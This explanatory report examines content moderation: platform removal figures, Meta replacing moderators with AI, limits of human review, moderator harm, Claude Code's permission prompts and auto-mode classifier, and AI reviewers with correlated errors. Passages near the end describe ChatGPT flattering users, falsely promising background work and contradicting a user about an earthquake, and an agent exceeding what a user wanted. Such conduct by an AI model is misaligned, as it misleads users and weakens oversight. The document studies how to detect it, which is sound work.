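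Prevalence avoids this problem because a company estimates it from a sample of everything people view. YouTube estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 went to videos that broke its rules, according to The Washington Post's *YouTube argues it's getting better at removing hate speech*. This was 70% lower than three years earlier. Facebook's first estimate for hate speech, from the third quarter of 2020, was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. There was no earlier estimate to compare it with, so it can't show whether the large increase in automated removals that spring had reduced how much hate speech people saw.

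### Meta's plans for its moderators

According to Social Media Today, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, a cut of nearly a quarter.

Software already made most of Meta's removals, but its share varied widely by subject. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

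| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 68% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |
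| All removals, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

Nearly half of the posts removed were spam. Without spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. For violence and incitement, people were involved in about 607,000 of the 683,000 removals. An average across all subjects is therefore a poor guide to how a company deals with threats.

These figures predate Meta's latest change of approach. On 19 March 2026 the company announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its moderators. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), Meta said that the new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods" and were better at tasks such as spotting scams and fake celebrity accounts. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that Meta would introduce the systems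 gradually over the next few years.

By June the schedule looked much faster. According to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, Meta had already replaced about 50% of human moderation and aimed to replace more than 90% by late 2026. These percentages seem to refer to the work that people used to do, rather than all moderation. If so, and if the cut applied evenly, the share of Facebook's EU removals that involve a person would fall from 19% in early 2025 to about 9%, and then to about 2%.

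It is too early to tell how the cuts affected enforcement. Social Media Today reports that from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Facebook's enforcement figures fell by about 30% for bullying and harassment and 19% for hate speech. Having fewer reviewers could explain the drop for bullying, since people handled most of those removals in 2025, but it can't easily explain the 27% drop for spam, which software handles almost entirely. Users may have posted less of all three, or Meta may have changed its rules or its software.

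### An outside check on the platforms

Most of these figures come from the companies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) provides figures from one of the independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms under EU law. The centre's staff look at the content and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and could accept about half of them.

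| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The centre found against the platform in 59% of these cases overall. For posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them for violence or crime, the figure was 75%.

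The centre decided a further 7,378 disputes, 72% of its decisions, in the user's favour by default because the platform didn't supply the content. Including these, users won 88% of the time, though in most of those wins nobody had judged whether the platform was right. Defaults like these may also account for much of the 85.5% success rate across all such bodies in late 2025, which makes that figure weaker evidence of bad moderation than it seems.

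Even 59% isn't an estimate of how often platforms get things wrong, because people go to the centre when they think the platform made a mistake and care enough to fill in a form and wait an average of 65 days. Three campaign groups that were looking for failures brought more than 1,000 disputes over posts that platforms had left up. These made up nearly half of the disputes over such posts that the centre reviewed, and the groups won 68% of them. Without their cases, the centre would still have found against the platforms a little under 60% of the time, but the other users had also chosen what to dispute.

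This selection explains how TikTok can report that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct while the centre overturned 83% of its decisions to leave up reported hate speech. The centre's figure comes from 291 disputed posts that TikTok had kept, and TikTok's comes from about 105 million pieces of content that its software had removed, so neither can be used to correct the other. The centre's cases show that 242 posts broke TikTok's hate speech rules and stayed online after someone had reported them, and an accuracy figure for removals doesn't include such posts.

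The report can't show whether cutting moderators made things worse, because it doesn't cover a comparable year before the cuts. It does show that outside review is a poor replacement for a company's own staff. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and of the more than 1,000 it made on the campaign groups' cases, it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

### Languages with few reviewers

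One of the three groups, digiQ, sent the centre hate speech in Slovak. The centre found against the platforms in 84% of those cases, compared with 64% for a Polish group whose disputes were mostly in Polish. The centre says the Slovak posts had either got past automated filters or never been assessed. Language may not explain the whole gap, because the groups chose different kinds of posts. DigiQ focused on slurs and calls for violence, while the Polish group focused on hate speech that politicians and other public figures had amplified, which may be harder to judge.

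However, moderation is likely to be worse in smaller languages. In 2020 Facebook's automated detection of hate speech improved in particular languages, such as English, Spanish, Arabic and Burmese, as the company extended or refined its tools for each. Users posting in other languages wouldn't necessarily have benefited.

Staffing also gets harder as a team shrinks, because a small team needs proportionally more spare capacity to avoid long waits. If a company cut both its English and Slovak teams by 40%, the wait in English might barely change, but Slovak might have nobody on duty at night. An EU-wide total of 3,738 moderators would not show this.

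### What carries over to chatbots

Platforms have cut large proportions of their reviewers and kept working, and software makes most of their removals. Chatbot companies could reasonably find this somewhat reassuring, but chats differ from public posts in several ways that affect what reviewers contribute.

Chatbots have almost no equivalent of the bystanders who report posts on social media, because nobody else is usually present in a private conversation. This may have little effect on the number of violations detected. Between April and June 2020, ordinary users flagged more than 15 million YouTube videos, but they were the first to detect only about 382,000, or 3%, of the 11.4 million that YouTube removed. Bystanders matter more as a check on the software, because they can notice what it missed. Nearly two in five of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe accepted came from people who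 wanted a platform to take down something it had left up.

As a result, a chatbot company that cut its reviewers would get complaints mainly about wrongful bans and very few about missed threats. A manager who relied on those complaints would conclude that the company was too strict, and might raise the threshold for flagging when it should be lowered.

A chatbot can refuse a request before any harm occurs, whereas a platform has to deal with videos that people have already uploaded. When Instagram acted on 79% less self-harm content, some of the posts it would otherwise have removed presumably stayed up. A chatbot's refusals don't depend on reviewers, so the 2020 figures probably exaggerate what would happen to ordinary chatbot users in the first few months with fewer reviewers. The figures are more relevant to cases where the model's reply isn't enough, such as when a user needs someone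 to contact a relative.

Intent also matters more in a chat than in a social media post. A moderator can often judge a video of a killing by itself, because it can distress viewers regardless of who posted it or why. A private conversation about a school shooting has no audience to harm, so the danger depends on what the user plans to do. Detecting copies also helps less with chats. Platforms can remove thousands of re-uploads of a video after one person has judged the original, but two people planning attacks won't type the same conversation.

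Facebook's figures suggest that how much software can handle could depend heavily on the type of content. Its software removed 99% of the spam but 11% of the violence and incitement, and a threat in a chat is much more like incitement than spam. Software may well be able to handle most of a chatbot's bans, since many of them probably involve fake or automated accounts. Newer language models may also have raised the 11% considerably since early 2025. Even so, TikTok's 94.1% doesn't show how many threats a chatbot company could safely leave to software.

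The two companies' responses in 2020 also don't apply equally well to chatbots. A chatbot company short of reviewers could copy YouTube and ban more people automatically, then restore those who appeal. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 look a little like YouTube's for spring 2020, with many more bans and a much higher share of successful appeals, although Anthropic hasn't said whether it made the same choice. YouTube's decision to withhold strikes would also be worth copying. For example, a company could suspend an account for a day until someone had read the conversation.

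It couldn't treat police referrals this way, because nobody can undo sending armed police to the wrong house. Without reviewers, it would probably have to leave those cases without action, as Facebook in effect did with some of its self-harm content. Meta seems to see the distinction. In its March 2026 announcement, quoted in Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, it keeps people in "a key role" for appeals against disabled accounts and for reports to law enforcement.

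## How well people review under load

Meta plans to keep people reviewing appeals and police referrals, which makes those decisions safer only if the reviewers notice when the software is wrong. The staffing calculations for a chatbot with 900 million users rest on the assumption that a reviewer who opens a real threat will always recognise it. Experiments suggest that people miss many of the cases they are looking for, especially when those cases are rare.

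### Rare things are easy to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

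People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which they looked at fewer objects in each image and decided more quickly that nothing was there. They also wanted stronger evidence before they reported a target. This is often sensible, because

odds of a real threat after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

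If half the cases are real threats, any evidence that points towards a threat makes one more likely than not. If one case in 100 is real, the odds start at 1 to 99, so to do the same, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely to come from a real threat as from a harmless user. A reviewer who waits for that much evidence will nearly always be right but will still dismiss some real threats. Since a missed threat does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, the reviewer should pass cases on for a second look well before that point.

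Professionals show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, up from about 0.3%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were visible enough that all six found them.

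The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. But they would presumably take more care over real patients than test images, which should have pushed the results the other way. Airport security officers are susceptible too, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Very rare targets may be even harder to spot. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

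### A queue in which 99% of the flags are false

In the example with 900 million users, 810 of the 90,810 flagged users (0.9%) posed a real threat, which is very close to the rare condition in these experiments. If reviewers missed 30% of those real threats, they would wrongly dismiss 243 a week. The software never flagged another 90, so even a fully staffed company would miss 333 of the 900 threats. If reviewers missed 12%, it would miss 187.

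Besides saving staff time, reducing false flags may therefore help reviewers catch more real threats. If the classifier raised a tenth as many false flags, each reviewer would see a real threat about once in 12 cases instead of once in 112, and the experiments suggest that people miss fewer threats when threats make up a larger share of what they review.

The percentages may not apply to chat review, because a radiologist searches an image for a small shape, while a reviewer reads text and the software can highlight the sentence that triggered the flag. But skimming a long conversation is also a search, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 100 flagged chats from crime novelists may want unusually clear evidence before taking the next case seriously. The effect should be weaker among specialists who handle escalated cases, because earlier reviewers have already removed most of the harmless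 ones.

### Following the software, and ignoring it

Reviewers of flagged chats also know that the software has found something suspicious. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, may lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The balance between the two depends on how often the AI is wrong. Time pressure didn't make the experts defer to the AI more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

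People can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared nearly 1,600 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Whether reviewers dismiss too much or approve too much probably depends on how often the software has been right. When 99% of flags are false, reviewers learn to discount them, including the real ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to disregard an automated aid. If a system recommends bans and is right 97 times in 100, reviewers would instead learn to approve its recommendations, including the wrong ones. The same company could have both problems if some of its reviewers check threat flags and others check recommended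 bans.

The effort it takes to disagree also affects how people review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. If a reviewer can approve a ban with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the company should expect fewer overturned bans, however accurate its software is.

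*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found a much weaker bias or none. Professional reviewers may therefore do better than the average experiment suggests, unless their employer sets a quota that gives them the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

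### A check that makes a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed about 40 policies that require people to oversee the software governments use to make decisions. The policies assume that people can do this, but Green found that the evidence mostly shows they can't. He argues that requiring oversight anyway is harmful, because officials can justify adopting a flawed system by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. That person can also be blamed when something goes wrong.

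Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they show that it is suitable for the task and that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

The argument about governments also fits account bans at technology companies quite well. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that the people who oversee Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule. A chatbot company that publicly says a person reviews every referral to the police gets credit for the safeguard, even if that person almost never disagrees with the software.

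Some evidence supports the common argument that companies can design review better. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. A company could use blind second readings of flagged chats to measure its reviewers' mistakes, and the readings might therefore prevent some of those mistakes too.

If two reviewers each missed 30% of threats independently, both would miss only 9%, so the company in the example would wrongly dismiss 73 threats a week instead of 243. But reading everything twice would take about 505 more reviewers, and two people who have spent all day on false alarms have probably both become harder to convince that a threat is real. Becker and colleagues note that studies of double reading for rare targets have had mixed results.

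A cheaper method is to add test cases with known answers to the review queue. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary images. Adding 50 test images to a run of 250, and telling the students afterwards whether they had been right, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. Further experiments suggested that the test images worked mainly by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only with targets similar to those in the tests. Test cases full of explicit threats might therefore do little to help reviewers catch a case like the warehouse worker's, in which the danger builds up from ordinary questions.

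The company in the example would have to add about 9,200 test cases a week to raise the share of real-looking threats from 0.9% to 10%. Reading them would take 51 more reviewers, a tenth as many as double reading would add. The extra test cases might also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also made people report more targets that weren't there. The students in Becker's experiment showed no such rise in false alarms. If there were one, each percentage point would mean wrongly escalating 900 more of the 90,000 harmless users in the queue each week.

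It isn't clear that test cases improve detection more than a second reader does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no improvement over having two people screen each image. Slowing reviewers down looks less promising than either, since forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect.

Test cases also measure how well reviewers perform. Airports in many countries already project images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of real bags and retrain officers who miss too many. A chatbot company could test its reviewers with old conversations in the same way, as long as it stopped each test before anyone called the police. This would partly meet Green's demand for evidence that oversight works. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published a miss rate for their reviewers, so for now the public has little reason to assume that they catch most of the software's mistakes.

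### What the work does to reviewers

Better review requires experienced reviewers, and the work can harm them. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day were worse off than those who saw it weekly or less.

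An earlier anonymous survey found moderate to severe distress in 35% of moderators, but people harmed by the job may have been more likely to respond. The newer survey's 80% response rate makes its figure more trustworthy for that one company. That figure may still be too low, because the survey covered only current staff and missed anyone who had quit because of the work. Neither survey shows how many of the moderators would have been distressed in another job.

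The moderators had been in the role for 21 months on average. If the team's size was steady and everyone was equally likely to leave in any month, the company would have to replace about 58% of them a year. The true figure could be much lower, because a growing team would also have a short average tenure. Moderators in the earlier survey had averaged more than four years. At 58%, a team of 505 would need about 290 new people a year. If each needed two months of training, the company would lose the equivalent of 49 full-time reviewers to training.

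Employers have tried to reduce the harm. Moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, though not significantly less distress overall. Meta says that its moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white, but neither setting would help someone who reads conversations about suicide all day.

The most severe findings come from court filings in Kenya rather than studies. Former Facebook moderators there are suing Meta and Sama, the contractor whose workers also labelled text for OpenAI. A psychiatrist assessed 144 of the 185 people in the claim and classed 81% as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). Even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, the share of all 185 would be 63%, far above anything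 in the surveys. However, people who sue over psychological harm are likely to be among the worst affected, and these claimants volunteered for the assessment. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports and said that its contracts with firms like Sama set expectations about counselling, training and pay.

The filings also describe quotas that gave Sama's moderators 70 seconds to judge each item, later cut to 50, according to *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026). The moderators say that managers monitored their activity to the minute and that confidentiality agreements kept some of them from telling a therapist what they had seen. Sama didn't respond to Odongo's questions.

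Cutting review time from 70 seconds per item to 50 lets the same team handle 40% more items, which makes a quota tempting when a queue is growing. Fifty seconds may be long enough to review a photograph. But at a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read only about 200 words in that time, so a chat that lasted several evenings would take far longer to review.

No court has yet decided whether the moderators' allegations are true. The first case dates from 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it and that it didn't employ the moderators, but Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases proceed in September 2024 (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). In April 2026 a judge ordered officials from Meta and Sama to be cross-examined on their written evidence (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*,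 2026).

The same month, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Outsourcing lets a technology company drop a whole workforce by ending one contract, but the company may have to train new workers from scratch if it needs those skills again. If the moderators win, companies may also have to pay for better care and shorter shifts. Each reviewer would then cost more and review less, but might stay in the job longer.

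### Users who approve nearly everything

Some companies ask their users to do the reviewing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file, so that the user could stop anything dangerous.

Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue. Someone who has to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, nearly all of them about harmless commands, stops reading them closely. Reviewers with a queue full of false flags face much the same problem, but Claude Code users are also trying to get other work done.

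Most commands sent for approval are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, so limiting how many decisions people make in a row might help.

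The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

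Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a classifier makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

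The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Under those conditions, human review raised the block rate by about half a percentage point.

An earlier version of the classifier did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company said at the time that someone who carefully checked every action might be worse off with auto mode, and it still advises people to review major changes to live systems themselves.

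Users can review carefully when the question seems worth their attention. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. Plans give people more to disagree with, so more careful review doesn't explain the whole gap. But a person who reviews one plan before the work starts is much more likely to catch a mistake than one who clicks through 50 commands during it.

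## Replacing reviewers with AI, and checking the replacement

In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, a classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6%. A chatbot company with a long review queue might reasonably consider replacing its reviewers with software too. Language models can already do much of what a reviewer does with a flagged chat, but finding out what they miss is expensive.

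### How a language model reviews a case

Most older classifiers learn only from examples. People label thousands of messages as allowed or forbidden, and engineers train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier isn't given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training.

A language model can take the policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that work this way. A company supplies its written policy and a conversation, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. For the warehouse worker, the model might connect the questions about shifts and cameras with the threat to the manager, and conclude that the chat breaks the rule against planning violence. In some systems, the model also gives a confidence score. The company's software acts on the verdict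 if the score is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a person.

OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. For self-harm and biology, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant conversations, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. Using Safety Reasoner lets OpenAI change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

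OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the safeguard models. The models' written reasoning can also contain invented material that doesn't match the company's policy, so a person who checks a verdict by reading only the explanation could approve a mistake.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner on an internal test. These scores understate how accurate the models are on individual policies, because the test applies several policies to each item at once and counts an answer as right only if it is right under all of them. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score 0.86^5, or about 47%.

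### When to pass a case to a person

Sending low-confidence cases to people works only if the model's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model either flagged each item or didn't, and most also gave usable confidence scores. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
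|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |

These small models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so their absolute scores matter less than the differences between them. Gemma and GPT-4.1-mini had nearly the same overall accuracy (83% and 85%), but GPT-4.1-mini missed more than three times as many harmful items. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could easily pick the worse one for detecting threats.

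All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. The usual correction, temperature scaling, converts a model's confidence to log-odds, divides the log-odds by a number fitted to labelled examples, and converts back. If that number is 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. The correction reduced the models' calibration error, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

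Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict or the order of the cases. A company that sends everything below 95% confidence to a person would now send that 99% case, but one that sends the least certain tenth would send the same cases as before. If the model labels a real threat harmless with high confidence, that case stays near the bottom of the review list. Sending the less certain half of the cases to people reduced the errors in the other half for every model, though by very different amounts, but half is a lot for a small team to read.

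Hu also tested four models built for moderation. They raised fewer false alarms and had better-calibrated confidence, but several missed more of the harms that their documentation didn't cover.

### AI judges for the chatbot's own mistakes

Allan Brooks's conversation went wrong because of what ChatGPT told him, and a reviewer looking for users who break the rules could have dismissed it. OpenAI has since used AI to look for this kind of failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes "AI judges", reasoning models that search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. Models then group the problems into themes.

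OpenAI has run this process on millions of conversations in several languages, using only chats from users whose settings allow it. In one conversation, a user had felt a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT kept insisting there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another, it promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. Nobody had to write a test for these failures beforehand, which is an advantage because a missing test had helped the sycophantic GPT-4o update get released.

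To check the judges, OpenAI compared them with human experts on a set of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. The newer the model, the closer its ratings were to the experts', with GPT-5 closest, then o3, then o1. GPT-5 also had the best balance of precision and recall. These results are good evidence that the judges are improving, but Sheahan reports them as a ranking rather than a rate of agreement with the experts, so they can't show that any of the judges is ready to act alone.

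The method's main weakness is that it starts from the user's mood. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. If a tenth of all conversations were like this (an invented figure), they would contain only about 18% of the violations. The method would also be bad at detecting flattery, because users often enjoy it. Brooks was excited for weeks before he became distressed. The method could also miss conversations in which someone got useful help with planning an attack, because that user would probably be pleased.

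### Models against professional moderators

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional moderators on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to identify videos with drugs and alcohol, death and war, or children's content, so that advertisers could avoid them. The table shows three of the models.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Cost |
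|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moderators | 98% | 97% | 98% | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 84% | 98% | 91% | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 91% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 87% | $419 |

The cheapest of these models cost 3% as much as the human moderators. Gemini-2.0-Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than the moderators did, but it also flagged about 23% of the safe ones. The models did worse on videos that weren't in English, and all of them classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. The moderators made odd mistakes too. One failed to mark a clip of a fictional serial killer as violent.

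Levi and colleagues work at Zefr, a brand-safety company that may have an interest in cheap moderation. But the comparison probably favors the human moderators, because the correct answers came from the same moderators, with a senior colleague checking a sample. The models are also several generations old now.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, was less encouraging. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. No classifier achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, a newer and more capable model, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many innocent ones. Performance was particularly poor in non-European languages.

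The two results are more consistent than they seem, because more than half of the Zefr videos were risky, compared with about one tweet in 345. If a model with Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rates had reviewed the tweets, it would have raised about 80 false flags for every correct one.

Hate speech is also an unusually hard test, because even trained annotators agree only moderately about what counts as hateful. The software often confused hate speech with tweets that were merely rude or that quoted hate to criticise it. Chat reviewers face a similar problem with crime fiction.

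The classifiers were still good at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so someone reading only those would find hate about 16 times as often as someone reading at random. Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system in which software ranks the tweets and moderators make the decisions. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, it would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could have prevented much of the exposure in German, but a comparable result in Arabic would have required at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue. They conclude that platforms should use AI to choose what moderators review and let the moderators decide.

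### Why a company might replace reviewers anyway

That recommendation assumes that human reviewers decide well, which is doubtful when real threats are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had added to their usual cases, and chat reviewers may do no better after a morning of false alarms. A model handles each case the same way, however many it has already reviewed that day.

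Software is also much faster and cheaper. At Flash-Lite's cost per video, checking the 90,810 weekly flags in the example with 900 million users would cost about $1,700, roughly the weekly pay of two reviewers at $20 an hour. Long chats could easily cost ten times as much to check, but the company would still save most of the cost of 505 reviewers. It could rent more computing power for an evening when thousands of flags arrive at once. If the model was good enough in Slovak, the company wouldn't need a Slovak speaker on the night shift.

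A model applies a policy more consistently than a team of people. When Hu ran models with three different random seeds, their error rates barely changed. Consistency also makes mistakes easier to fix, because the company can correct the policy once and rerun every old case. OpenAI apparently didn't recheck its earlier bans when it loosened its criteria for calling the police. A model could have rechecked them in an afternoon and might have flagged the Tumbler Ridge account again.

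A model can also connect signs that appear weeks apart. OpenAI added automated notes about earlier chats, along with related training, and found that safe responses improved by 52% in tests where a risk to other people built up across conversations. A human reviewer would need a long time to read the same history.

Replacing reviewers with AI would also reduce the harm that review does to people. Fewer strangers would read users' most private conversations, and fewer workers would spend their days reading about suicide. If the company kept some reviewers for the gravest cases, they would read less in total, but a larger share of it would be disturbing. They would need shorter shifts and better care than a general team.

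These are strong reasons to let software handle most bans, as long as a banned user can reach a person on appeal. They are weaker reasons to let it dismiss threats, because a user whose threat was wrongly dismissed won't complain.

### When both models miss the same threat

A second check helps only if it catches cases that the first one missed. Suppose a chatbot fails to recognise 10% of dangerous conversations, and the model reviewing its conversations also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of dangerous conversations (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they miss the same conversations, 10% get past both.

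Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. When both have the same miss rate *m*,

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better of two answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With a correlation of 0.56, the chatbot and its reviewer would both miss about 6% of dangerous conversations. Out of 900 real threats, that would be 54, compared with 9 if their errors were independent.

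Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that a panel of *n* is worth as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

By this measure, the three leading models were worth 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten smaller open-weight models was worth about 3.5. Choosing a reviewer from another company didn't obviously help either. The average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and the small open-weight ones was much lower (0.07), but the small ones were wrong much more often. A mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than the three leading models alone (93.3%).

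Part of the overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, every good judge will seem to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the answers at random and found little effect, but they did this with the weaker models, which made many more mistakes of their own.

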